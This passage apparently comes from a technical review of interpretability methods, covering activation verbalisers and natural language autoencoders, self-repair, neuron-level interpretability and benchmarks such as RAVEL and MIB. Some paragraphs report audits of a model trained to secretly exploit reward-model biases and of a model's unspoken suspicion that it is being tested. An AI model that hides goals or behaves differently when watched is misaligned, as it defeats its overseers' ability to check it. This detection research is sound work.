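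The trained verbaliser never saw the text, so it must have read at least the country from the activations. But it could have supplied the currency from its training. To test this, Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the input text from a layer's activations, then had an ordinary Llama model answer from the reconstructed text. This two-step method matched or beat the trained verbaliser in four of the six categories. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the same problem for oracles, which can answer many questions by recovering the surrounding text.

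Researchers can also run the explainer without inserting any activations. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that an oracle answered more readily without activations than with them.

Descriptions can also lead to more accurate answers than the text does. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's age, native language or historical period. For almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate reading NLA descriptions of its own activations than reading the document. The activations apparently contained inferences that the model couldn't report when asked. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the documents alone, so the information was in the text, and whether descriptions beat the text depends on which model reads it.

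### Swapping the activation

A description should change when the activation does. Lek and colleagues compared descriptions of closely related sentences, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A description that mentions only a loan is equally useful for both. After a few hundred training steps, the matching description typically made the right answer 3 to 11 times as probable as the mismatched one, up from 2 to 3 times at the start. The NLAs' descriptions therefore contained details from the activations, even though their false claims increased.

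That experiment concerns facts in the text. To test for facts stored only in the target model, Li and colleagues trained it on facts about invented people and then gave it only their names. When each person's attributes fitted the name, the trained verbaliser identified the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the attributes, its accuracy was 3%, and its answers matched the unshuffled attributes better than the ones the target had learned. When the attributes were also invented, its accuracy was zero.

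They then taught a set of invented facts to the verbaliser but not to the target. A faithful verbaliser should have failed, but this one scored between 0.12 and 0.45, depending on the attribute. When both models had learned the facts, it scored between 0.15 and 0.33, so the target's knowledge made no visible difference. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so the scores were probably partly luck.

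Even a good explainer can fail this test, because the model it describes may not retrieve someone's favourite food when it reads only a name. Karvonen and colleagues used their own version of the test with shuffled attributes. They raised accuracy from about 5% for an untrained explainer to 14% in open models, and reached 35% with Claude Haiku 3.5. The open models that had learned the facts answered more than 80% of direct questions correctly but scored near chance on yes-or-no versions, so their activations may not have held the facts reliably.

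The best evidence that descriptions contain information beyond the prompt comes from models trained to hint at a secret word without ever using it. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Neither the prompt nor the oracle's training contained the secret, so the oracle must have obtained it from the activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the model trained on the secret word. NLA descriptions of the difference revealed the word for most of the models tested.

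An audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is harder to interpret. They studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained on text about a fictional study of biases in reward models (the models that score answers during training) and had learned to exploit those biases secretly. AI agents equipped with an NLA found the cause without access to the training data, while agents with SAEs didn't reliably do so. But the verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model, so it had information about the fictional study in its own weights. A cue such as a recipe with too much chocolate might have been enough for it to mention the study. The descriptions did depend on which activation the verbaliser received, since NLAs for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Starting the verbaliser from the original Haiku would separate what comes from the activation from what comes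 from the verbaliser's weights.

### Editing the description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, and passed both versions through the reconstructor R:

Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text)

They then added a multiple of Δ to the model's activation at the line break. About half the time, the model ended the next line with "mouse" or "house". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect in Opus 4.6. In Haiku 3.5, replacing it at a layer where earlier work had located the planning consistently produced "mouse".

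In another experiment, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description produced a Δ that made odd numbers much more common, and a random vector had less effect. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme experiment, because the edit didn't mention the new answer. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

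*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that such results don't make the reconstruction score evidence that a description explains an activation. In the description "this state fires on words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news", the first clause may be enough to identify the activation. The second describes what the activation does, but affects the score only by changing the reconstructed vector. A false account of the activation's role that changed the vector in the same way would get the same score. The paper accepts that editing "rewarded" changed the model's behaviour, but argues that the state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs.

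The argument about the score is correct, and the editing experiments have a further weakness, which is that Δ depends only on the two texts. If the verbaliser had invented the rabbit, the reconstructor would still have produced the same Δ, and adding it might still have led the model to "mouse". The experiments show that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that the model uses, but they are weaker evidence that the verbaliser described the original activation correctly. A useful control would be to make the same edit in a description of an unrelated activation and see whether the resulting Δ works as well.

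The problem is most serious for claims that nobody can check directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. They found signs of suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of these the model never voiced any. The rate tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic, and it rose or fell as expected when they steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test. But as the critique points out, a state that only represents how artificial a prompt looks could respond in the same way. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, describes the method as one that "does speak for itself", whereas the technical paper advises looking for themes in the descriptions and confirming them by other means.

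### Predicting behaviour

A description of what a state does should help predict what the model will do when something changes. Bazzani and Mossing marked the correct option in 30 multiple-choice questions, then marked a wrong option in the next one. If the model answered wrongly, they removed the mark to see whether it had caused the error. A judge tried to tell from an NLA description whether it had. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, although reconstruction continued to improve. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study in which NLAs and other activation-based methods were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that an oracle couldn't reliably tell which of two answers a model was about to give (AUROC 0.55, where 0.5 is chance).

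Researchers can also train explainers to make such predictions. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, ran patching experiments and trained explainers to predict whether each patch would change the output, and to what. Unlike reconstruction, this objective penalises a wrong account of an activation's effect. They found that models explained themselves better than other models did, even larger ones. For describing activations, some of this advantage may come from compatible vector spaces. Aligning a 70-billion-parameter explainer's activations with those of the 8-billion-parameter target raised its score from 13 to 34, though copies of the target still scored about 50.

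## Are neurons faithful because they are native to the model?

An SAE may learn latents that the network doesn't use, and a language model that describes activations may make up details. MLP neurons avoid both problems because the network itself computes their activations. Each neuron's contribution to the residual stream is also easy to state exactly, since it is the neuron's activation times a fixed column of the MLP's second matrix, W₂.

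Being native to the model guarantees only that a neuron is part of the network. Suppose that c is the evidence for a cat's face in an image and f is the evidence for the front of a car. A neuron that computes max(0, c + f) is as much a part of the network as one that computes max(0, c), but it responds to two unrelated things. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) makes the general point that an axis of a privileged basis can still have several meanings. Researchers can also misjudge a neuron's importance when they ablate it, or give it the wrong label.

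### Self-repair after ablation

When a researcher removes a component, later components receive a different input and may change what they do. This effect, called self-repair, can make an important component look unimportant, as happened with the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how later layers compensate for an ablated attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They compared each attention layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is the change in that logit when they ablate the layer, replacing its output with its value from another prompt, and let the later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect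 was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation can also disrupt later layers, which would be expected to make the total effect larger. A later attention layer often contributed more after the ablation, and late MLPs that normally suppress the top answer suppressed it less. In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads on ordinary text. They define

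self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so that ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

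Some of this repair involves no other head or neuron. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the division amplifies everything that remains:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Here S′ is the value after ablation. Suppose the original logit is 10, S/S′ is 1.02 and the head's direct effect is 0.5. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair.

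Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that compensate for an ablation behave the same way all the time, although the name "self-repair" suggests that the network detects damage and responds to it. Suppose a head adds 4 to the correct logit, and a later neuron always subtracts half of whatever the head adds. Together they add 2, so ablating the head lowers the logit by 2 instead of 4, because the neuron then has nothing to subtract.

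They tested this idea in four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53–57% of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal in these neurons gradually, from its natural strength (λ = 1) through no signal (λ = 0) to the signal for the opposite statement (λ = −1), and measured how much each later unit contributed to the verdict. They fitted the contribution as

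E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" doesn't depend on the altered neurons. A backup that only switches on after damage would stay flat and then rise, whereas a unit that always opposes the signal should follow a straight line with negative γ. Of the 81 later units that the change could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues had selected the later units because their output vectors promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so these proportions say little about neurons in general. The evidence for a standing opposition is good on this task, but it doesn't rule out real backups elsewhere.

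An ablation on its own therefore measures a net effect, which can hide compensation by other components. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a way to find these backups by removing the main components, then ablating each remaining component as well to see which effects have grown. In GPT-2's name-completion circuit, this picked out the known backup heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact network.

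### Labels that depend on the text

Researchers usually label a neuron by looking at the text that activates it most strongly. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that this can be unreliable when the text comes from one source. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they began with dates. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases.

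Two annotators studied 25 randomly chosen BERT neurons in four datasets. They looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained a neuron's top-activating sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and in 14% of the random sets. But a neuron's pattern changed with the dataset, and each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Each dataset occupied its own region of BERT's activation space, and nearby sentences in that space tend to be similar, so the sentences at the extreme end of almost any direction will have something in common.

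Bolukbasi and colleagues found that directions chosen at random did as well as neurons, with patterns in 82% of the sets. By "neurons" they meant coordinates of BERT's final-layer vector, which aren't a privileged basis, so this result doesn't extend to MLP neurons. The experiment shows that a label needs testing on several kinds of text.

### The older case against neurons

By 2023, most researchers had turned away from neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls some of the reasons. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a one-layer language model at Anthropic, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. *Neuron-Based Explanations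 of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in the image model AlexNet, principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons did.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) added a causal comparison of SAE latents and neurons. It looked for the units that Pythia-70M, a small model, uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 SAE latents accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it.

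Arora and colleagues found that such comparisons were flawed because earlier studies had taken their "neurons" from the MLP's output, after multiplication by W₂. Like BERT's final-layer coordinates, the output coordinates aren't a privileged basis. When they repeated the agreement test on Llama 3.1 8B using the actual neurons, which are the activations before that multiplication, the resulting circuits were about 100 times smaller.

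### A hundred neurons for one task

The test uses pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents" and "The parent", and measures how strongly the model prefers the correct form of the verb. Arora and colleagues scored each neuron's influence on 300 pairs, kept the highest-scoring neurons and replaced all the others with their mean activations. On 40 new pairs, a circuit of roughly 100 neurons was enough to control the choice of verb. A circuit of about 200 scored nearly perfectly on both sufficiency and completeness.

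Part of the improvement came from a better way of scoring neurons. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages gradients at several points between two inputs and can be noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which freezes or simplifies the nonlinearities so scoring takes only one backward pass. They used this simplified model only to choose the neurons and ran the final test on the original model, so errors in the simplification can't inflate the result.

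They also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, they found 257 influential neurons, picked out 23 with especially meaningful labels and sorted these into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Amplifying or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Across 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron was usually enough to make the model name the state instead of its capital. This is direct evidence that individual neurons can have large and understandable effects. But the 23 neurons make up less than a tenth of the circuit, and the researchers chose them because their labels made sense.

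### How many jobs does a neuron have?

Cammarata's essay, published in October 2026, treats each neuron as having two poles, one for positive and one for negative activations. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

According to Cammarata, many of a neuron's apparently unrelated responses are extensions of a single function. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" as training continued, and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw the neuron only after training might call it polysemantic. Cammarata also reports that ordinary improvements to an early image model's architecture made 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none. This suggests that superposition wasn't what had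 made that model's neurons hard to interpret.

The 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges this and adds that the share also changes with how many weak activations one includes. The Titanic neuron, for example, also activates more weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. An auditor could count the Titanic, other voyages and steam engines as one job or as three. The figure is best read as a rough estimate by someone who has looked at many neurons.

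The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more exact measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. If the original loss were 2.0, for example, this would lower the typical probability of the correct next token by about 6%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

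Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later neurons use its output, then grouped the neuron's activations by these connections. Most neurons had only one group, or one with far more causal influence than the rest. Grouping activations by connections is more useful than grouping them by similarity between texts because it reflects how the network uses the neuron.

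AI agents then ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. From the description alone, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, which made the task easy. A harder test ablated the neuron and substituted activations predicted from its description. For strong activations, this reversed 73% of the reversible damage, so if 80% of the total damage were reversible, it would have reversed 58% of the total. Doing well on this test still requires much more than a plausible label, since the predicted activations have to work inside the network.

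Shabalin and Piotrowski had found that many transcoder latents closely match neurons. They also measured how easily a judge could tell one unit's activating texts from another's in Gemma 3 4B. With texts from the strongest activations, the judge did about as well for neurons as for transcoder latents, but it did noticeably worse for neurons when the texts came from the whole range of activations. The case for neurons therefore depends on whether the network still works without their weaker activations.

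### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron that fires on unrelated inputs may still do the same thing each time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in which one neuron promotes the word "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs but has one function when judged by its output. An automated description based on the activating text didn't mention "John".

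Shone and Dunlap read neurons' output vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The Jacobian measures how a small change in one layer's activations would affect what the model goes on to output. Because it varies with context, the lens averages it over many positions in text, producing one matrix per layer. Applying this matrix to a neuron's output vector gives a list of words that the neuron tends to promote.

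With this method, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so knowledge can be spread over many neurons and still be interpretable.

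The 1% figure doesn't contradict the older finding that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, because it is based on the concepts neurons add, not the inputs they respond to. For example, the "John" neuron fires in two unrelated contexts but counts as adding one concept. The figure is also a share of sampled cases, not of neurons, so it isn't directly comparable to Cammarata's 90%.

The J-lens is also a readout tool, although the neurons are native. If a vector makes "bank" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, the average effect is zero and the lens misses it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy slopes that corrupt the average. Their improved version sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each and combines these with learned weights, so it is itself an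 external module. Shone and Dunlap's experiments with switching neurons off and moving their outputs are therefore important because they test the readings on the model itself.

Readings of neurons are at least good enough to help detect harmful text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons partly by their descriptions and J-lens readings, then used those neurons as detectors. The neurons generally did better than keyword search, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

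### Larger models and unusual text

The measurement by Tigges and colleagues that the network can do without most activations comes from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the study measured how many neurons it had to keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models also have many more neurons, so the number needed still rose:

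| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

In every family, the number of neurons grew more slowly than the model. More neurons make a full explanation of one prediction very long, but they don't make any single neuron harder to understand, so these results don't affect Cammarata's claim about jobs.

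The share of neurons needed per token is a more serious problem. If Gemma 3 27B needs 21.5% of its neurons on each token, the average neuron matters on about a fifth of all tokens. Many of those activations fall outside the most extreme 6%, where Tigges and colleagues found most of the influence, and in the range where Shabalin and Piotrowski found neurons harder to interpret.

Tigges and colleagues qualify the 92.2% figure in the same study. They kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, but they also kept all the neurons in an extra expert that processes every token. Counting that expert, they kept about 18% of the model's active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together would have reduced this to 12%, which is still a smaller share than for the largest Gemma model.

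Routing may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends mostly computer code to one expert, the neurons in that expert will fire mostly on code regardless of what they compute. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where routing depends much less on the token itself.

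testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises the question of which text the results come from. People want to interpret models partly to anticipate behaviour in new situations, so the post asks for tests on randomly generated patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, on gibberish, and on prompts designed to get around safety training. It reports no measurements, but the concern is reasonable. An average can hide concentrated damage: a rise in loss of 0.058 per token could come from a rise of 5.8 on one token in a hundred. And neuron 221 in BERT had a convincing label until Bolukbasi and colleagues changed the dataset.

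Tigges and colleagues have a partial answer. They had a model write text from the descriptions, and this text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions therefore hold for some text outside that corpus. But this only tests text written to fit a description, so it can't find unusual inputs that activate the neuron for a reason the description leaves out.

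### Sparse weights and split weights

Researchers can also train a network so that its own units are easier to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* does this by forcing most of the weights to be zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections. For simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. In one circuit, which closes a quotation in computer code, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head then uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the mark's type from the second. No dictionary or probe defines these units. But such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and a circuit in a sparse model doesn't explain a model that already exists. The researchers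 tried to connect sparse models to existing ones by training maps between their activations, but these maps are also external modules.

Parameter decomposition splits the weights of an existing network into parts. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, look for parts that add up to the original weights, W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ, such that each part is simple and only a few are needed for any one input. The method recovered the known mechanisms of small toy networks, but it took a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made it more practical by using simpler parts, each a rank-one matrix. A small trained network estimates which parts are needed for an input, and the output has to stay the same when random amounts of the others are removed. *Decomposition of Small Transformer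 Models* (2025) extended this approach to transformers and found parts of GPT-2 small related to topics such as golf and basketball. Because the parts add up to W, the decomposition has no reconstruction error, unlike an SAE. But many different sets of parts add up to W, just as 5 can be 2 + 3 or 1 + 4. Which set the method finds depends on the training objective, so the parts need the same checks as an SAE's latents, with new random seeds and null models.

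## Which units do best when all take the same test?

Researchers usually choose the tasks and scores they use to test their preferred units. Those choices can affect the results more than the units do, as Arora and colleagues found when they remeasured the neuron circuits for verb agreement. A benchmark fixes the model, the inputs and the score, so only the units vary.

### Changing one fact about a city

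Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, tested whether a unit carries one attribute of an entity without carrying the others. Suppose a researcher has a subspace that is supposed to hold a city's continent. The researcher runs the model on "Tokyo is a large city", copies the subspace's value, and inserts it while the model reads "Paris is in the continent of". The model should now answer "Asia". After the same swap in "People in Paris speak", it should still answer "French". The score is

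Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso)

where Cause is the share of swaps that change the target attribute as intended, and Iso is the share that leave the other attributes alone.

The full dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. These are the scores for Llama2-7B, in percent, on entities and on prompts that the researchers had held out of training:

| Units | How the researchers chose them | New entities | New prompts |
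|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation vector | No choice needed | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | Classifier trained on labels | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE latents | Classifier trained on labels | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Subspace from a probe | Probe trained on labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Plain coordinates | Mask trained on swaps | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS subspace | Rotation trained on swaps | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS subspace, also trained to spare other attributes | Rotation trained on swaps | 60.1 | 65.6 |

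The SAE latents scored slightly below 50%, the score for an edit that changes nothing. Only the DAS subspaces scored clearly above it, and even for DAS a perfect score may be impossible. All the supervised methods had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude, which suggests that these attributes are entangled in Llama2 itself.

We can't tell from the table whether coordinates are better units than SAE latents, because the researchers chose them differently. They chose coordinates by training on swaps, which selects units for their effect on the output, and chose latents with a classifier, which selects units that predict a label. Swapping latents also replaced the activation with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, which could disturb other attributes even if the latents were the right ones.

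### The same supervision for every unit

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) removed the first of these problems in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. In the track on causal variables, they trained a mask on swaps in the same way for plain coordinates, principal components and SAE latents. They compared these with DAS and with swapping the whole vector, and scored each by interchange intervention accuracy against a small program.

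One program describes a model as answering multiple-choice questions by finding the position of the right answer and then retrieving the letter printed there. To tell the position and letter variables apart, the researchers use a second question with a different correct position and different letters. Swapping in the second question's position should make the model give the first question's letter at that position, while swapping in the second question's letter should make it give that letter.

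The table shows percentages for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The last three variables come from RAVEL's city data, and ARC is a set of school science questions.

| Variable | DAS | Coordinates | Principal components | SAE latents | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, simple questions | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
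| Answer letter, simple questions | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Answer position, ARC | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Carried digit in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| Continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

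DAS had the highest average on all of these variables. Even with the same supervision, SAE latents averaged 1 to 14 points lower than plain coordinates in all 16 comparisons across the Llama and Gemma models. At the best layers the gap was smaller, and the latents were a point ahead for Gemma's continent and language variables.

Mueller and colleagues summarise this as SAE features being no better than "neurons", by which they mean any coordinates. Nearly all the coordinates here belong to the residual stream, so the result is not evidence about MLP neurons. It isn't good evidence that residual coordinates are meaningful units either, because a mask can have a large effect even if no single coordinate means anything. If a variable lies along a direction spread evenly over all the coordinates, swapping any half of them moves the activation about halfway along that direction.

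Some rows are also less informative than others. The whole vector scores 100% for the answer letter at its best layer because it already contains the answer by then, so a perfect score there isn't evidence of a good method. For the carried digit, every method was at chance on Gemma and did poorly on Llama, but we can't tell from a low score whether the method missed the variable or the model doesn't compute it.

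### The head start of supervised methods

DAS trains on the same kind of swaps that the test uses and optimizes the same score. A mask also trains on these swaps, but it can only choose among existing units, while DAS can learn whatever direction works. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat DAS as an upper reference for unsupervised methods. Part of its lead over SAE latents comes from this supervision.

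Testing on held-out data limits this advantage. RAVEL's two splits test entities and prompt templates that the method never saw. MIB has a private test set, with new names and objects in the name-completion task, and entrants must upload their units for scoring. DAS also did well on the simple multiple-choice questions, where it had only 110 training examples, so its scores there can't come from memorising the test.

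New examples of the same task don't change what the score measures, which is why the false direction in GPT-2's MLP also passed on new sentences. RAVEL's Iso score helps as an extra check, because a direction that damages the activation indiscriminately will change other attributes too. But the best DAS variant was also trained on the Iso score, so the score isn't an independent test of that variant.

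*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on MIB. One team entered the causal-variable track, with two versions of DAS that add non-linear functions during training. On Llama, the simpler version raised the average score for a city's country from 58% to 70%, and the best layer's score from 64% to 79%. It made almost no difference for the carried digit (53% against 54%).

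Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible non-linear module may itself compute the variable, and they ask for more controls. This may be less of a concern here because the team used the extra network in the more elaborate version only during training. Still, a higher MIB score could mean either that a method is better at finding the model's variable or that it is better at finding ways to control the model's output.

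### Dictionaries built from labels

Supervision doesn't have to involve training on outputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built dictionaries for GPT-2's name-completion circuit by averaging. Each sentence has three relevant attributes: the name to be given as the answer, the repeated name, and which of them comes first. The vector for the answer "John" in some attention head is

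u(answer = John) = mean activation when the answer is John − overall mean activation

Adding one such vector for each attribute to the overall mean reconstructs the activation well. To change the answer from John to Mary, the researchers subtract one vector and add another. They then compare the model's output with its output when they patch in activations from a real sentence about Mary. The two outputs agree more than 80% of the time, which shows that single attributes can be edited simply at these heads.

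An SAE may divide the same information differently, so requiring one latent per name would be unfair. Instead, the researchers used a search to choose which latents to remove and which to add for each edit. They also measured how much of the original activation each edit removed, because an SAE with a separate latent for every combination of attributes could otherwise pass by replacing the whole activation at once.

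In the 2024 preprint, SAEs did clearly worse than the labelled dictionaries. Those trained on general web text often needed changes to 32 or more latents to have a noticeable effect. They did no better than SAEs with frozen random decoder directions that the researchers had trained on the task's own sentences. (Korznikov and colleagues later found a similar overlap between trained and partly random SAEs on RAVEL.)

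The published version, which has the same title (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025), is more favourable to SAEs. Gated and TopK SAEs, two newer designs, came close to the labelled dictionaries while changing only two latents per edit. But the researchers had trained these SAEs on the task's sentences and had set the TopK ones to use three latents at a time, matching the number of attributes. The SAEs in MIB came from public collections intended for general use, so part of their deficit may come from the training data rather than from sparse dictionaries as such.

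The known circuit also showed why an SAE can miss a unit that matters. In one head, the correct name and the repeated name were about equally important to the output, but SAEs found latents for many of the correct names and few of the repeated ones. The vectors for the correct names were slightly longer, so reconstructing them reduced the training loss more. When the researchers shortened those vectors, the SAEs began to find latents for the repeated names.

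### Circuits with and without a known answer

MIB's other track compares ways of finding circuits of native components. It measures faithfulness f with the normalised score for sufficiency, at circuit sizes from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. If k is the share of connections kept, then

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that perform the task well, and the circuit–model distance (CMD) is zero for circuits that match the model. The two measures therefore separate two conflicting uses of "faithfulness". If f were 1.3 at every circuit size, CPR would be 1.3 and CMD would be 0.3.

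Neither measure shows whether a method has found the right connections, because nobody knows the right connections in an ordinary model. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained 86 small transformers to contain known circuits. They start with a program with known steps and assign each step to particular heads or MLPs. They then train the model to give correct answers, and to change its output when an assigned component is swapped just as the program's output would change if the matching step were swapped. The training also penalises any effect from swapping unassigned components, which otherwise tend to do part of the computation.

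Mueller and colleagues trained a network with a planted circuit for name completion, so researchers can compare the same methods on planted and ordinary networks. For the planted circuit, AUROC measures how well a method ranks true connections above false ones.

| Method | Planted circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch every connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
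| Estimate from one gradient, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Estimate from one gradient, patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Gradients averaged along a path between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Gradients averaged along a path between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Similarity of connected vectors, no intervention | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

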